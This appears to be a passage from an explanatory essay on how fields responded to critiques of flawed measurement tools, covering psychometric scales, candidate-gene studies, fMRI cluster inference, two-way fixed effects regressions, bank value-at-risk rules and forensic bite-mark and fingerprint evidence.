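One reply is that a test is useful if it predicts who will finish a training course, whether or not ability is a quantity. Michell accepted that such tests may be useful, but argued that successful prediction does not show why a test works. A quantitative ability is only one possible explanation. The reply is good enough for some purposes. If a college admits the 100 applicants with the highest scores, any rescaling that keeps the order selects the same 100 people. But the reply doesn't justify saying that a pupil whose score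 rose from 20 to 30 improved as much as one whose score rose from 70 to 80.

In a more technical reply, *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) conceded that Michell was right about classical test theory, which defines a person's true score as the average over endless imaginary repetitions of the test. Nobody can carry out those repetitions, so the theory fits any test. But they argued that he was wrong about item response theory, which treats each answer as the result of an unobserved attribute, or latent variable, such as ability.

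The simplest such model is the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty:

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty)).

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. The logarithm of the odds is ability minus difficulty, so the two factors add up as in conjoint measurement, but with room for error. Psychometricians regularly reject models like this one for not fitting the data.

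A good fit supports several assumptions at once, including that ability is a quantity, that nothing else affects the answers and that the curve has the right shape. Borsboom and Mellenbergh admit that no one can test the first assumption alone, but reply that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. They also point out that a quantity can exist even if double cancellation fails, since a badly written question, for example, might mislead the most able people into looking for a complicated answer.

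This reply does answer Michell, because it shows that psychometricians risk being wrong, but it is less convincing as evidence for equal units. If people answered without error, everyone above a question's difficulty would get it right and everyone below it would get it wrong. The answers would reveal only the order of people and questions. All the information about distances in the Rasch model comes from how often people make errors, so the units depend on the assumed shape of the curve. In a 1993 passage quoted in *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?*, Cliff also found the evidence for interval scales "not compelling because of the amount of error involved".

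The two sides agreed about everyday research. Borsboom and Mellenbergh regretted that psychologists often just add up the answers and call the total a measurement, without trying to justify it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters* describes the same habit and argues that it threatens recent efforts to make findings replicable.

### Was this domestication by redefinition?

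Stevens granted that most psychological scales only put people in order, but he changed the definition of measurement to include this. Psychologists could keep using their usual averages, so no one had to recompute older results. Textbooks adopted his definition, and his four types of scale spread through the social sciences. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, thought the typology ignored long-standing objections from statisticians, and they report that software designers were using it to guide statistical packages by the early 1990s. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, adds that psychometrics courses typically leave out the theory that would let students ask whether an attribute is a quantity.

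Changing the definition was defensible, because the physicists' version was too narrow, as temperature shows and as Luce and Tukey later proved. Philosophers still have little consensus on what measurement is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. Stevens's scheme could have made psychologists more careful, because it required them to find out which type of scale they had before choosing a statistic. Most kept the broad definition and the permission to use averages but skipped that step.

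Researchers who use item response theory come closer to absorbing the criticism, because they test their models and discard some of them. Those who rely on summed questionnaire scores often came closer to rejecting it, since they ignored it and continued as before.

Psychologists can check rankings and predictions without assuming that a test's units are equal, so these conclusions mostly stand. Claims about who changed more are much less secure. If therapy lowers severe patients' average score from 40 to 20 and mild patients' from 20 to 10, it seems to help the severe patients twice as much. But on a logarithmic scale, which keeps every patient in the same order, the two improvements are equal. Choosing between these conclusions requires evidence about the units, which a summed score doesn't provide.

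## Which fields gave up or repaired a faulty tool, and how?

Genetics, brain imaging and economics all changed their routine practice after critics showed that a tool was faulty, but they treated their older findings very differently. Critics in these fields could offer another method that did much the same job, whereas psychologists who accepted that a summed questionnaire score lacks equal units had no simple replacement for it.

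### Candidate genes

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's risk of depression. In the 1990s reading DNA was expensive, so researchers looking for the genes responsible tested a few that seemed biologically relevant. In a candidate-gene study, they measured a variant of such a gene in a few hundred people and tested whether it was more common among those with depression.

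The favourite candidate was SLC6A4, a gene that affects how the brain handles serotonin, the chemical messenger on which many antidepressants act. Part of this gene comes in a short and a long version. In 2003 the psychologist Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, counted almost 200 genes that researchers had tested for a link with depression, but few research groups agreed.

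The main flaw was that the samples were far too small. The strongest genetic variant in a 2018 study of depression raises the odds of the illness by only about 4%. Detecting it with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold takes about 34,100 people. The median sample in 103 studies of genes and environments from 2000 to 2009 was 345. A test on 345 people would find the variant significant about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a variant with no effect. A significant result is therefore almost no evidence that the effect is real, and about one in five significant results would point in the wrong direction.

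Researchers could also run many tests. Someone who checks four variants against five measures of depression has 20 chances of a significant result. If the tests are independent and none of the variants matters, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Journals then favoured significant results. In the same 103 studies, 96% of new findings were significant, but only 27% of attempts to replicate earlier findings were.

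In 2019 Border and colleagues tested the most popular candidates, 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. They registered their main analyses in advance and used data from 621,214 people, with 62,138 to 443,264 in each analysis. For 16 of the genes they could identify a single most-studied variant, and they tested these variants for association with up to eight measures of depression, such as a lifetime diagnosis and the severity of current symptoms.

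One of about 120 tests of the variants' direct effects passed a lenient significance threshold of about 0.003, and the variant it tested changed symptom scores by less than 2%. None of the variants had a significantly different effect in people who had suffered trauma or poverty. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes. Border and colleagues found a link for one of them, DRD2, when they combined all its common variants, but only in one of their two datasets.

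Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies miss real effects because they measure depression crudely. Border and colleagues simulated this problem. Even if a coin toss had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma, they would almost certainly have detected an effect large enough that a study of 1,000 people would have a 50% chance of finding it. Their measures also showed the expected effect of childhood trauma, which raised the odds of a depression diagnosis by about 66%.

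Such large datasets existed because geneticists had already moved to another method. In a genome-wide association study, researchers test common variants across all of a person's DNA instead of choosing genes in advance. This became practical in the mid-2000s, when cheap chips could measure hundreds of thousands of variants. A million independent tests at the 0.05 threshold would produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million. The resulting threshold of 5 in 100 million keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole study to about 5%.

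The variant that takes 34,100 people to detect at a threshold of 0.05 takes about 172,000 at the stricter genome-wide threshold. No single laboratory could recruit that many patients, so research groups had to pool their data.

The new method spread quickly, but *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression* describes how it found nothing clear for depression for years. Geneticists kept the threshold and enlarged the samples. The 2018 study compared 135,458 people with depression with 344,901 without it, and identified 44 regions of DNA linked to depression. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a more recent review, reports that dozens to hundreds of regions have been found so far, each with a very small effect.

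Border and colleagues concluded that the earlier findings for the 18 genes were false positives and that depression researchers should abandon the approach. Genetics journals had already begun to act. In 2012 *Behavior Genetics* announced much stricter standards for candidate-gene papers, including correction for multiple tests. Psychiatric geneticists have mostly accepted the critique, including its conclusion about old results, but researchers in other fields have been slower. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested three more candidate genes in *Association Between FoxO1, A2M, and TGF-β1, Environmental Factors, and Major Depressive Disorder*. Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues (2022) were still collecting such studies in *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* to see which genes were associated with the illness. Small studies are still cheap to run, and an author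 can usually find a journal that will publish them.

### Cluster inference in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Analysis software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each a few millimetres across, and tests every voxel for a difference between two tasks or two groups of people. Because it runs so many tests, researchers try to control the familywise error rate, the chance that an analysis reports any false positive anywhere in the brain.

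They can do this by setting a very strict threshold for each voxel, but that misses many real effects. Most preferred cluster inference, in which the software first keeps every voxel that passes a fairly loose threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. It then groups neighbouring voxels that passed into clusters and reports only clusters so large that noise alone would produce one in no more than 5% of analyses.

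Noise can produce larger clusters when neighbouring voxels are more similar. The standard software assumed that this similarity is the same throughout the brain and falls with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. In reality it falls quickly at first and then much more slowly. *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease*, a brain-imaging study, used a more realistic curve. With the study's fitted values, the correlation between voxels falls to one half at about 4.4 millimetres. A Gaussian curve with the same halfway point gives a correlation of 0.03 at 10 millimetres and practically zero at 20, while the fitted curve gives 0.13 and 0.05. Noise can therefore form larger clusters than the software allows for, and the software wrongly reports some of them as brain activity.

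The error matters most with a loose first threshold, which produces large clusters that extend into the range where the Gaussian curve is wrong.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, measured the actual error rate using brain scans of 396 healthy people at rest. They analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task with invented timings. They also drew two groups at random and tested for a difference. Since nobody had done a task and the groups differed only by chance, any significant cluster was a false positive. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings in the three main software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), reported 3 million such analyses.

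| Method | Share of analyses with a false positive |
|---|---|
| Clusters, first threshold of 0.01 | typically 15–40%, at worst 70% |
| Clusters, first threshold of 0.001 | typically 5–15% |
| Any cluster of about ten voxels, first threshold of 0.001 | mostly 50–90% |
| Single voxels with a strict threshold | mostly below 5% |
| Permutation test, comparing two groups | about 5% |

The first, second, fourth and fifth methods have a stated error rate of 5%, while the ten-voxel rule was a common practice with no stated error rate.

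The permutation test was the main substitute. If two groups do not differ, their labels are interchangeable. The software shuffles the labels thousands of times and records the largest cluster each time. A cluster found with the original labels counts as significant only if it is larger than 95% of the recorded clusters. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the correlation, because shuffling the labels does not change the correlation within the scans.

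The permutation test had false-positive rates as high as 40% when researchers tested a single group. A follow-up paper, *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018), traced much of this to physiological noise, including signals from large veins. Cleaning the scans and testing for both increases and decreases in activity brought the rate back to about 5%.

*Cluster failure* first said that its results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question, roughly the entire literature. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols wrote that he regretted this number and gave his own rough estimate. He assumed that 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, that 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, that 79% of those used clusters, and that 24% of those used a first threshold of 0.01 or looser. That left about 3,500 papers. The journal at first declined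 to publish a correction, saying that it changed the interpretation, not the facts, but later agreed. The 2018 follow-up lowered the estimate again, to about 2,500 of 23,000 studies.

Nichols also estimated that about 13,000 papers made no correction for multiple tests. Those papers probably have a worse problem than the ones that made headlines. His estimate fits an earlier survey, cited in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, in which 41% of 241 studies reported no formal correction.

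Cox, Chen and colleagues, who maintain the AFNI software, disputed how serious the failure was. Their paper, *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), called the conclusions of Eklund's team "unnecessarily alarmist". The 70% figure was the worst of more than 3,000 results and did not come from AFNI. Eklund's team had also found a 15-year-old bug in AFNI, which its maintainers corrected in May 2015. Cox and colleagues calculated that the bug had added only 3 to 5 percentage points to the error rate at the looser threshold and 1 or 2 at the stricter one.

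Flandin and Friston replied on behalf of SPM in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017). They wrote that the failure at low thresholds was "well known", because the theory behind the method holds only for high ones. They argued that the results supported the standard method when it was used properly. They also objected that Eklund's team had given every person the same invented task timing, so some of the supposed false positives could reflect real fluctuations shared by many people. The 2018 follow-up used a different timing for each person, and the error rates were no lower.

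The software makers were right that 70% was a misleading summary, but typical rates of 15–40% are still three to eight times the stated 5%. The problem was also not well known to users. SPM's default threshold was 0.001 and FSL's was 0.01, and users mostly kept the default. In a sample that Nichols used, 78% of FSL studies had a threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with 9% of SPM studies. Choong-Wan Woo and colleagues recommended in *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses* (2014) that the default be no looser than 0.001, but FSL did not change its default until after the 2016 paper.

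Developers then repaired the software quickly. By January 2017, AFNI offered both a permutation test and a more realistic correlation curve. *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes both. In April 2017, ten months after the paper appeared, the developers of FSL raised the default first threshold to 3.1 standard deviations, a p-value of about 0.001. They also added a trial version of a permutation option to its main analysis program. Researchers still sometimes use the looser threshold of 0.01. The Alzheimer's study used AFNI's new curve and the 0.001 threshold for its main results, but also reported results at 0.01.

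Researchers could not correct the older findings so easily, because few laboratories had kept their scans in a form that others could use. In one reanalysis of data from a study of how people process words and objects, a cluster's p-value rose from 0.018 under FSL's standard method to 0.249 under the permutation test. Without the scans, readers can judge a result only by its published numbers. Eklund and his co-authors advise readers to be most sceptical of papers with no correction and of clusters that barely passed at the 0.01 threshold. Very large clusters with tiny p-values would probably remain significant. Brain imaging researchers applied the critique to new work, but most old results remain uncorrected and open to doubt.

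### Two-way fixed effects in economics

Economists often study a policy that some states adopt before others. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compare the change in a state that adopts the policy with the change over the same period in a state that does not. If the employment rate rises by 3 percentage points in the first state and 2 in the second, they estimate that the policy raised it by 1 point. This assumes that the rate would have changed by the same amount in both states without the policy.

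When many states adopt the policy at different times, economists usually combined all the data in a two-way fixed effects regression:

outcome = state's usual level + common effect of the year + *β* × (1 if the policy is in force, otherwise 0).

Economists read the regression coefficient *β* as the average effect of the policy. Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille found that 19% of the empirical articles in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2012 used a regression of this type.

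The flaw appears when the policy's effect changes over time. Suppose a training programme raises employment by 1 percentage point in its first year and 4 in its second, and that employment would otherwise stay at 50%. State A starts the programme in year 2 and state B in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 50 | 51 | 54 |
| State B | 50 | 50 | 51 |

The programme has been in force for three state-years, with effects of 1, 4 and 1 points, an average of 2. The regression gives an estimate of −0.5, which would mean the programme reduced employment.

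The regression reaches this figure by averaging two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, employment rises by 1 point in A and stays the same in B, which correctly gives an effect of 1. Between years 2 and 3, B starts the programme and gains 1 point. The regression uses A as the control for B, but A already has the programme, and its employment rises by 3 points as the effect grows. The second comparison therefore gives 1 − 3 = −2, and the average of the two is −0.5.

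We can also write the estimate as a weighted sum of the true effects: 1 × (A's effect in year 2) − ½ × (A's effect in year 3) + ½ × (B's effect in year 3). A's effect in year 3 has a negative weight, so the better the programme works for A that year, the lower the estimate.

Adding a state C that never adopts the programme and stays at 50% only partly fixes the problem. The regression then gives 1, because the weight on A's second-year effect, the largest in the data, rises only to zero.

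Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that when states start a policy at different dates and keep it, the regression is always an average of such two-group comparisons, some of which use states that already have the policy as controls. In *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018), de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille derived the weights directly and found that early-adopting states and the last years in the data are the most likely to get negative weights. The weights cause no such trouble if each state's effect stays constant over time, even if effects differ between states. But *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of this work, points out that constant effects are often implausible.

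*Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), a paper on overdose deaths, explains that this error can make the estimate positive even when every true effect is negative. A policy that reduced deaths in every state could therefore appear to increase them.

Several groups of economists developed replacements at nearly the same time. Most of these methods compare states that have the policy only with states that do not yet have it, estimate the effect for each starting date and year, and average the results with weights the researcher chooses. When the example includes state C, they recover effects of 1, 4 and 1 and the correct average of 2. Without C, they can estimate only A's first-year effect, because every state has the programme by year 3.

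The main papers circulated from about 2017 to 2018, and their authors released free software. In April 2023 Stata, a statistics program that many economists use, added built-in commands for two-way data with varying effects. The critique thus took about five years to reach standard software. Economists needed no new data to act on it.

Some researchers still defend the old regression. Its replacements use fewer comparisons, so their estimates are usually less precise. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) offers tests for whether effects follow the same path in states that started at different dates. If they do, it argues, the old regression is probably close to unbiased and considerably more precise. But the tests may miss differences in a small dataset, where researchers would most like the extra precision. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel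 Data* (2023) goes further and does not treat negative weights as necessarily a reason to reject the regression. It notes that parallel trends, which the new methods also assume, often hold only approximately. This is a fair defence when effects are stable, but not in a case like the training programme, where the regression gets the sign wrong.

Economists could also recheck older results, because many journals already required authors to share their data and code. Goodman-Bacon reexamined a study of American laws that let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. The original regression found that these laws reduced suicide by about 3 deaths per million women. Comparisons with states that never changed their laws gave a reduction of about 5. Comparisons that used states that had changed their laws earlier as controls for those that changed later gave an increase of about 3.5.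 These made up about a quarter of the total weight, so the regression had probably understated the benefit. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille reanalyzed a study of newspapers and voter turnout, and their method raised the estimated effect of an additional newspaper from 0.26 to 0.43 percentage points.

In finance and accounting, Andrew Baker, David Larcker and Charles Wang reanalysed several published results and found that the conclusions often changed substantially. In a larger reanalysis, Albert Chiu and colleagues reran 49 political science studies with six of the new estimators. The estimates varied a great deal but were mostly in the same direction as the originals. The more common problems were too little data to give a clear answer once effects could vary, and little evidence for parallel trends. These 49 studies are a better guide to the flaw's typical effect than examples that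 critics chose to illustrate it.

An earlier critique required much more work from economists. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that the large statistical models governments used to forecast the effects of policy were unreliable for that purpose, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Past data might show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher, but if a government raises inflation on purpose, workers will come to expect it and demand higher wages, and the relationship may disappear. Correcting the regression does not solve this, so Lucas wanted models built from people's preferences, their expectations and the technology available to firms, which he thought would stay the same under a new policy. Economists spent decades building such models, and many central banks began to rely on them only in the 2000s. Economists still disagree about whether the models forecast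 well, and rerunning old studies with a new software command could not settle the question.

### How the three repairs compare

In all three fields, critics could show the tool's failure with evidence that was hard to dismiss as a matter of opinion. Brain-imaging researchers ran the standard software on scans with no real effect to find. Economists can put known effects into a small table and see that the regression estimates them incorrectly. Geneticists didn't know the right answer in advance, but their samples were so large that the effects reported in small studies should have been obvious. Researchers could also keep their old questions. Geneticists still look for variants linked to depression, and economists still estimate what a policy did.

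The effort needed to switch varied much more. Changing a threshold in FSL takes seconds, and rerunning a regression may take an afternoon, but the genome-wide method required hundreds of thousands of DNA samples and cooperation between rival laboratories. Whether old results could be checked also depended on what researchers had kept. Geneticists could test an old claim on new people without the original data, and economists could rerun the original files. For most old brain-imaging studies, researchers had published only pictures and short tables of results, so the conclusions remain in the literature with no practical way to find out which are false.

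## What happens when courts and regulators rely on the disputed numbers?

Bank regulators and criminal courts depend on measurements that other people make. A regulator uses a bank's own estimate of its possible trading losses to decide how much capital the bank must hold, and a jury may convict because an examiner says a fingerprint is the defendant's. Outside users like these could keep a faulty tool in use, because the laws and court decisions that refer to it change slowly. They could also force a field to change, because regulators and judges, unlike most critics, can refuse to accept its results.

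### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Capital is a bank's own money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. Regulators have long decided how much capital a bank needs for its trading by using value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has only a small, specified chance of exceeding over a given period. If a portfolio's one-day VaR at 99% is $10 million, it should lose more than that on one day in 100. The Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors from 27 jurisdictions agree on common standards, describes VaR as a measure of the "worst expected loss". The word "worst" is misleading, because a 99% VaR marks only where the worst 1% of losses begins.

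Expected shortfall at 97.5% is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The two portfolios in this table have the same VaR, but one could lose $500 million in a day.

| Out of 1,000 equally likely days | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Best 975 days | lose less than $10 million or make money | lose less than $10 million or make money |
| Next 15 days | lose $10 million | lose $10 million |
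| Next 9 days | lose $11 million | lose $11 million |
| Worst day | loses $11 million | loses $500 million |
| VaR at 99% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected shortfall at 97.5% | $10.4 million | $30 million |

Regulators check a bank's VaR by counting the days on which losses exceed it. There should be two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. Portfolio B passes this check as often as A, because the check doesn't measure the size of the losses. VaR can therefore have exactly its stated error rate and still miss the losses most likely to ruin a bank.

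Traders can also exploit this gap. Suppose a trader sells insurance for $1 million that has a 0.8% chance of costing the bank $100 million. Because that chance is below 1%, the 99% VaR shows no loss, while the 97.5% expected shortfall is $31 million. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) concluded that VaR had given banks an incentive to take this kind of risk.

### The Basel rules from 1996 to 2026

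In 1996 the Basel Committee allowed banks to use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for trading. The text, on the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) website, required them to calculate value at risk (VaR) daily at 99% confidence, using price moves over ten trading days and at least one year of data. A bank had to hold capital equal to the previous day's VaR or three times its average VaR over the last 60 business days, whichever was higher.

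Tripling VaR gave banks considerable protection against heavy tails. If losses have a tail exponent of 3, a loss above three times the 99% VaR is 27 times rarer than a loss above the VaR itself. It would happen in one ten-day period in 2,700, or about once a century. But heavy tails were only part of what went wrong in the 2008 crisis. The calculation holds only if the VaR is right, and before the crisis it often wasn't. The Basel Committee found that banks had relied on fairly recent data, which made their estimates too low after calm years. The rules also assumed that banks could sell or hedge any position within ten days, and in the crisis they often couldn't.

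In 1999 the mathematician Philippe Artzner and colleagues criticized VaR and proposed alternatives that account for losses larger than the VaR figure. Two years later Jon Danielsson and colleagues, in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, told the Basel Committee that its models underestimated the risk of large losses. The committee kept VaR anyway. In its first repair after the crisis, in 2009, it made banks add a second VaR calculated from a period of market stress.

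The Basel Committee proposed expected shortfall in an early version of its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) and settled on a 97.5% confidence level the next year. When it adopted the new standard in January 2016, it said the change would help to capture "tail risk".

If losses follow a normal curve, the VaR at 99% is 2.33 standard deviations and the expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34, so a bank would need almost exactly the same capital under either measure. With a tail exponent of 3, expected shortfall is about 11% higher than VaR, and for Portfolio B it is three times as high. The committee therefore changed what it measured much more than how strict the measure was for an ordinary portfolio. Other parts of the reform could have larger effects. For example, the new rules require data from a stressed period, and if prices were twice as volatile in that period, the capital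 requirement doubles under either measure.

VaR also remains part of the new rules. Supervisors test banks' models by counting the days when losses exceed VaR, partly because an average of rare losses is much harder to check against a year of results.

Ten years after the Basel Committee adopted expected shortfall, many large banks still don't have to use it. The committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025) reports that the revised market risk standards were in effect in nearly 40% of its 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025.

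| Jurisdiction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Canada and Japan | in force |
| European Union | starts on 1 January 2027, with temporary relief until the end of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | fixed formulas start in 2027, banks' own models on 1 January 2028 |
| United States | proposed in March 2026, not yet final |

The American proposal would replace VaR with expected shortfall, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, expects the Fed to vote on the final rules in December.

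Governments have delayed the rules partly because they are waiting for one another. The European Commission says in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) that it postponed them twice so that European banks wouldn't be at a disadvantage to foreign competitors, especially American ones. It can't postpone them again, so for three years any bank whose requirement would rise under the new rules can instead apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. The financial news service IFR reports that the British regulator also cited uncertainty about other countries when it delayed the rules for banks' own models.

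Even where the rules are in force, few banks calculate expected shortfall to comply with them. A bank does so only if it uses its own model, and each trading desk must first pass demanding tests. Otherwise it uses the standardised approach, a set of fixed formulas that the committee calibrated with expected shortfall. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Canada's BMO and Switzerland's UBS chose the formulas. The European Commission describes the use of banks' own models as very limited worldwide. It has temporarily loosened the tests, but *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that this has done little to encourage European banks to use their own models. Risk managers expect further reforms to increase the use of these models only slightly, according to *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory,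 risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026).

The Basel Committee incorporated the critique into its standards, but banks' practice has changed much less. This is only partly a failure, because the committee also thought that regulators had come to depend too much on banks' own models, and a fixed formula gives a bank less room to choose a model that makes its risks look small.

### Matches without error rates

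For decades, American fingerprint examiners told juries that they were 100% certain of a match, or that the match excluded everyone else in the world. Some said their method had an error rate of zero. They reasoned that no two fingers are alike. But crime-scene prints are often small and smudged, and the uniqueness of fingers doesn't establish how often an examiner confuses two similar prints.

A jury needs that error rate to judge how strongly a match suggests that a person left the print. Suppose one of 20 people left a print, and each is equally likely to have done so. An examiner compares it with one person's prints and declares a match. If the examiner never misses a true match but wrongly matches one innocent person in 24, the chance that the matched person left the print is about 56%. If the false-match rate is one in 604, the chance is about 97%. Studies of fingerprint examiners have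 produced both false-match rates.

In 2004 the FBI linked a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and several examiners agreed. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks, until the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

Five years later, a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the forensic disciplines in *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. It concluded that no method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. It called for an independent federal institute to oversee forensic science, but Congress never created one.

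In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of leading scientists, went further. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, argued that when a method depends on an examiner's judgment, researchers can show that it is valid only by giving many examiners samples whose true source is known and counting their mistakes. The council found that fingerprint comparison was valid by this standard, though with a higher error rate than jurors might expect, and that bite-mark analysis was far from meeting it.

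Prosecutors mostly rejected the report. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt its recommendations on what courts should admit, and the National District Attorneys Association attacked the report. In 2017 her successor, Jeff Sessions, let a national commission on forensic science expire. The department published a longer rebuttal in 2021, arguing that scientists can establish validity in other ways. That is true of some methods, such as chemical tests with known physical properties, but the argument is much less convincing for methods in which a person compares two patterns and forms an opinion.

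### Bite marks

A bite-mark analyst compares an injury on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth. American courts have often traced their acceptance of this evidence to *People v. Marx*, a 1975 California case. The bite in that case was unusually deep, and the court acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks. Later courts still cited the decision to justify admitting weaker evidence.

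At a murder trial in Texas in 1987, a dentist told the jury that there was only a "one to a million" chance that someone other than Steven Chaney had left a bite mark. No study supported this figure. In 2015 two forensic dentists, Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty, showed photographs of 100 injuries to 39 analysts certified by the profession's American board. They first asked whether the photographs were good enough to judge whether the injury was a human bite. The analysts were unanimous in only four cases. Such disagreement at the first step makes any later judgment about who left the mark unreliable.

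In a 2023 review, NIST found that research does not support the three main premises of bite mark analysis: that the pattern of a person's front teeth is unique, that skin records the pattern accurately, and that analysts can interpret the marks accurately. By then, the certifying board had stopped allowing its members to name one person as the biter, but it still defended a more limited use of the method.

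Courts have been slow to reconsider old convictions. Texas's highest criminal court declared Chaney innocent in 2018, after a 2013 state law gave prisoners a way to challenge convictions based on discredited science. Alabama courts refused Charles McCrory a new trial even though the dentist who testified against him had withdrawn his conclusion, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. In 2025 a Louisiana judge overturned the conviction of Jimmie Duncan, who had spent more than 25 years on death row after a trial that included bite-mark evidence.

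Bite-mark analysis is the clearest case of rejection of criticism in forensic science, because many courts and practitioners kept relying on the method without evidence that it worked. Unlike the economists' tools, it couldn't be repaired with a better formula, because no formula can recover a pattern that the skin never recorded. DNA from saliva can sometimes identify the biter, but that replaces the dentists' method rather than repairing it.

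### Fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners did measure their error rates. In 2011 Bradford Ulery and colleagues published a study, done with the FBI, in which 169 examiners compared prints whose source the researchers knew. Miami-Dade's police laboratory ran another in 2014. The president's council calculated the false-match rates for both studies using only the cases in which examiners reached a definite conclusion.

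| Study | False matches | Rate | Upper 95% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without suspected clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

It isn't obvious that we should leave out the clerical errors, since an examiner who writes down the wrong answer in a real case can also send an innocent person to prison.

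Neither study gives the error rate in real cases. The examiners knew they were being tested, and they could avoid mistakes by calling difficult comparisons inconclusive. But no two examiners in the FBI study made the same false match, so a second examiner working independently would probably have caught most of these errors. The examiners who confirmed the match to Mayfield, however, knew the first examiner's conclusion. A newer study by Austin Hicklin and colleagues (2025) used prints from database searches, which tend to produce close lookalikes. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.2% of comparisons between prints from different people, and one examiner made most of these errors.

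Fingerprint examiners' testimony in court has changed less. Since 2018 the Justice Department has barred its examiners from claiming that their method is infallible or that a match excludes every other person. They may still testify to an "identification", and the rules don't require them to tell the jury the measured error rate. In 2017 a US Army laboratory began reporting a statistical measure of how similar two prints are, but few others followed. When Henry Swofford and colleagues surveyed fingerprint examiners in 2021, 98% still reported categorical conclusions.

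Judges have mostly continued to admit fingerprint evidence. In January 2002 the federal judge Louis Pollak ruled that examiners could not tell a jury that two prints matched, then reversed the decision two months later. An amended federal rule, in force since December 2023, requires the side offering an expert to show that the opinion probably reflects a reliable application of the method. According to the accompanying note, forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty if their method is subjective. The field has accepted the demand for error-rate studies but mostly kept its old way of reporting a match.

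### Do outside users freeze a tool or force change?

The bite-mark cases are good evidence that reliance by courts can keep a disputed method in use. Judges can admit a method because earlier judges did, without new evidence that it works, and each further conviction gives prosecutors another reason to defend it. In banking, mathematicians had proposed alternatives to VaR more than a decade before regulators agreed to replace it. Regulators then had to coordinate across countries, whereas an economist can change a regression command alone.

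The strongest evidence that outside users can force change comes from microscopic hair comparison, in which examiners judged by eye whether a hair could have come from a suspect. In 2002 Max Houck and Bruce Budowle used DNA to check 80 pairs of hairs that FBI examiners had found to be similar, and nine of the pairs came from different people. DNA tests later cleared three men in Washington whose convictions had involved hair evidence. The Justice Department and the FBI then agreed to review old cases with defence lawyers. By 2015 they had examined 268 trials in which examiners' testimony had helped the prosecution, and found scientifically invalid statements in 257 of them. There was often other evidence against the defendants, so these errors don't prove that all 257 were innocent. Few research fields have checked their old results so systematically, and the FBI did so because prisoners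 and their lawyers had a reason to demand it.

Legislatures can force change too. In 2012 California's highest court upheld William Richards's murder conviction, even though a dentist had recanted his testimony about a bite mark. The legislature changed the law in 2014 so that courts could treat recanted expert testimony as false evidence, and in 2016 the same court overturned the conviction.

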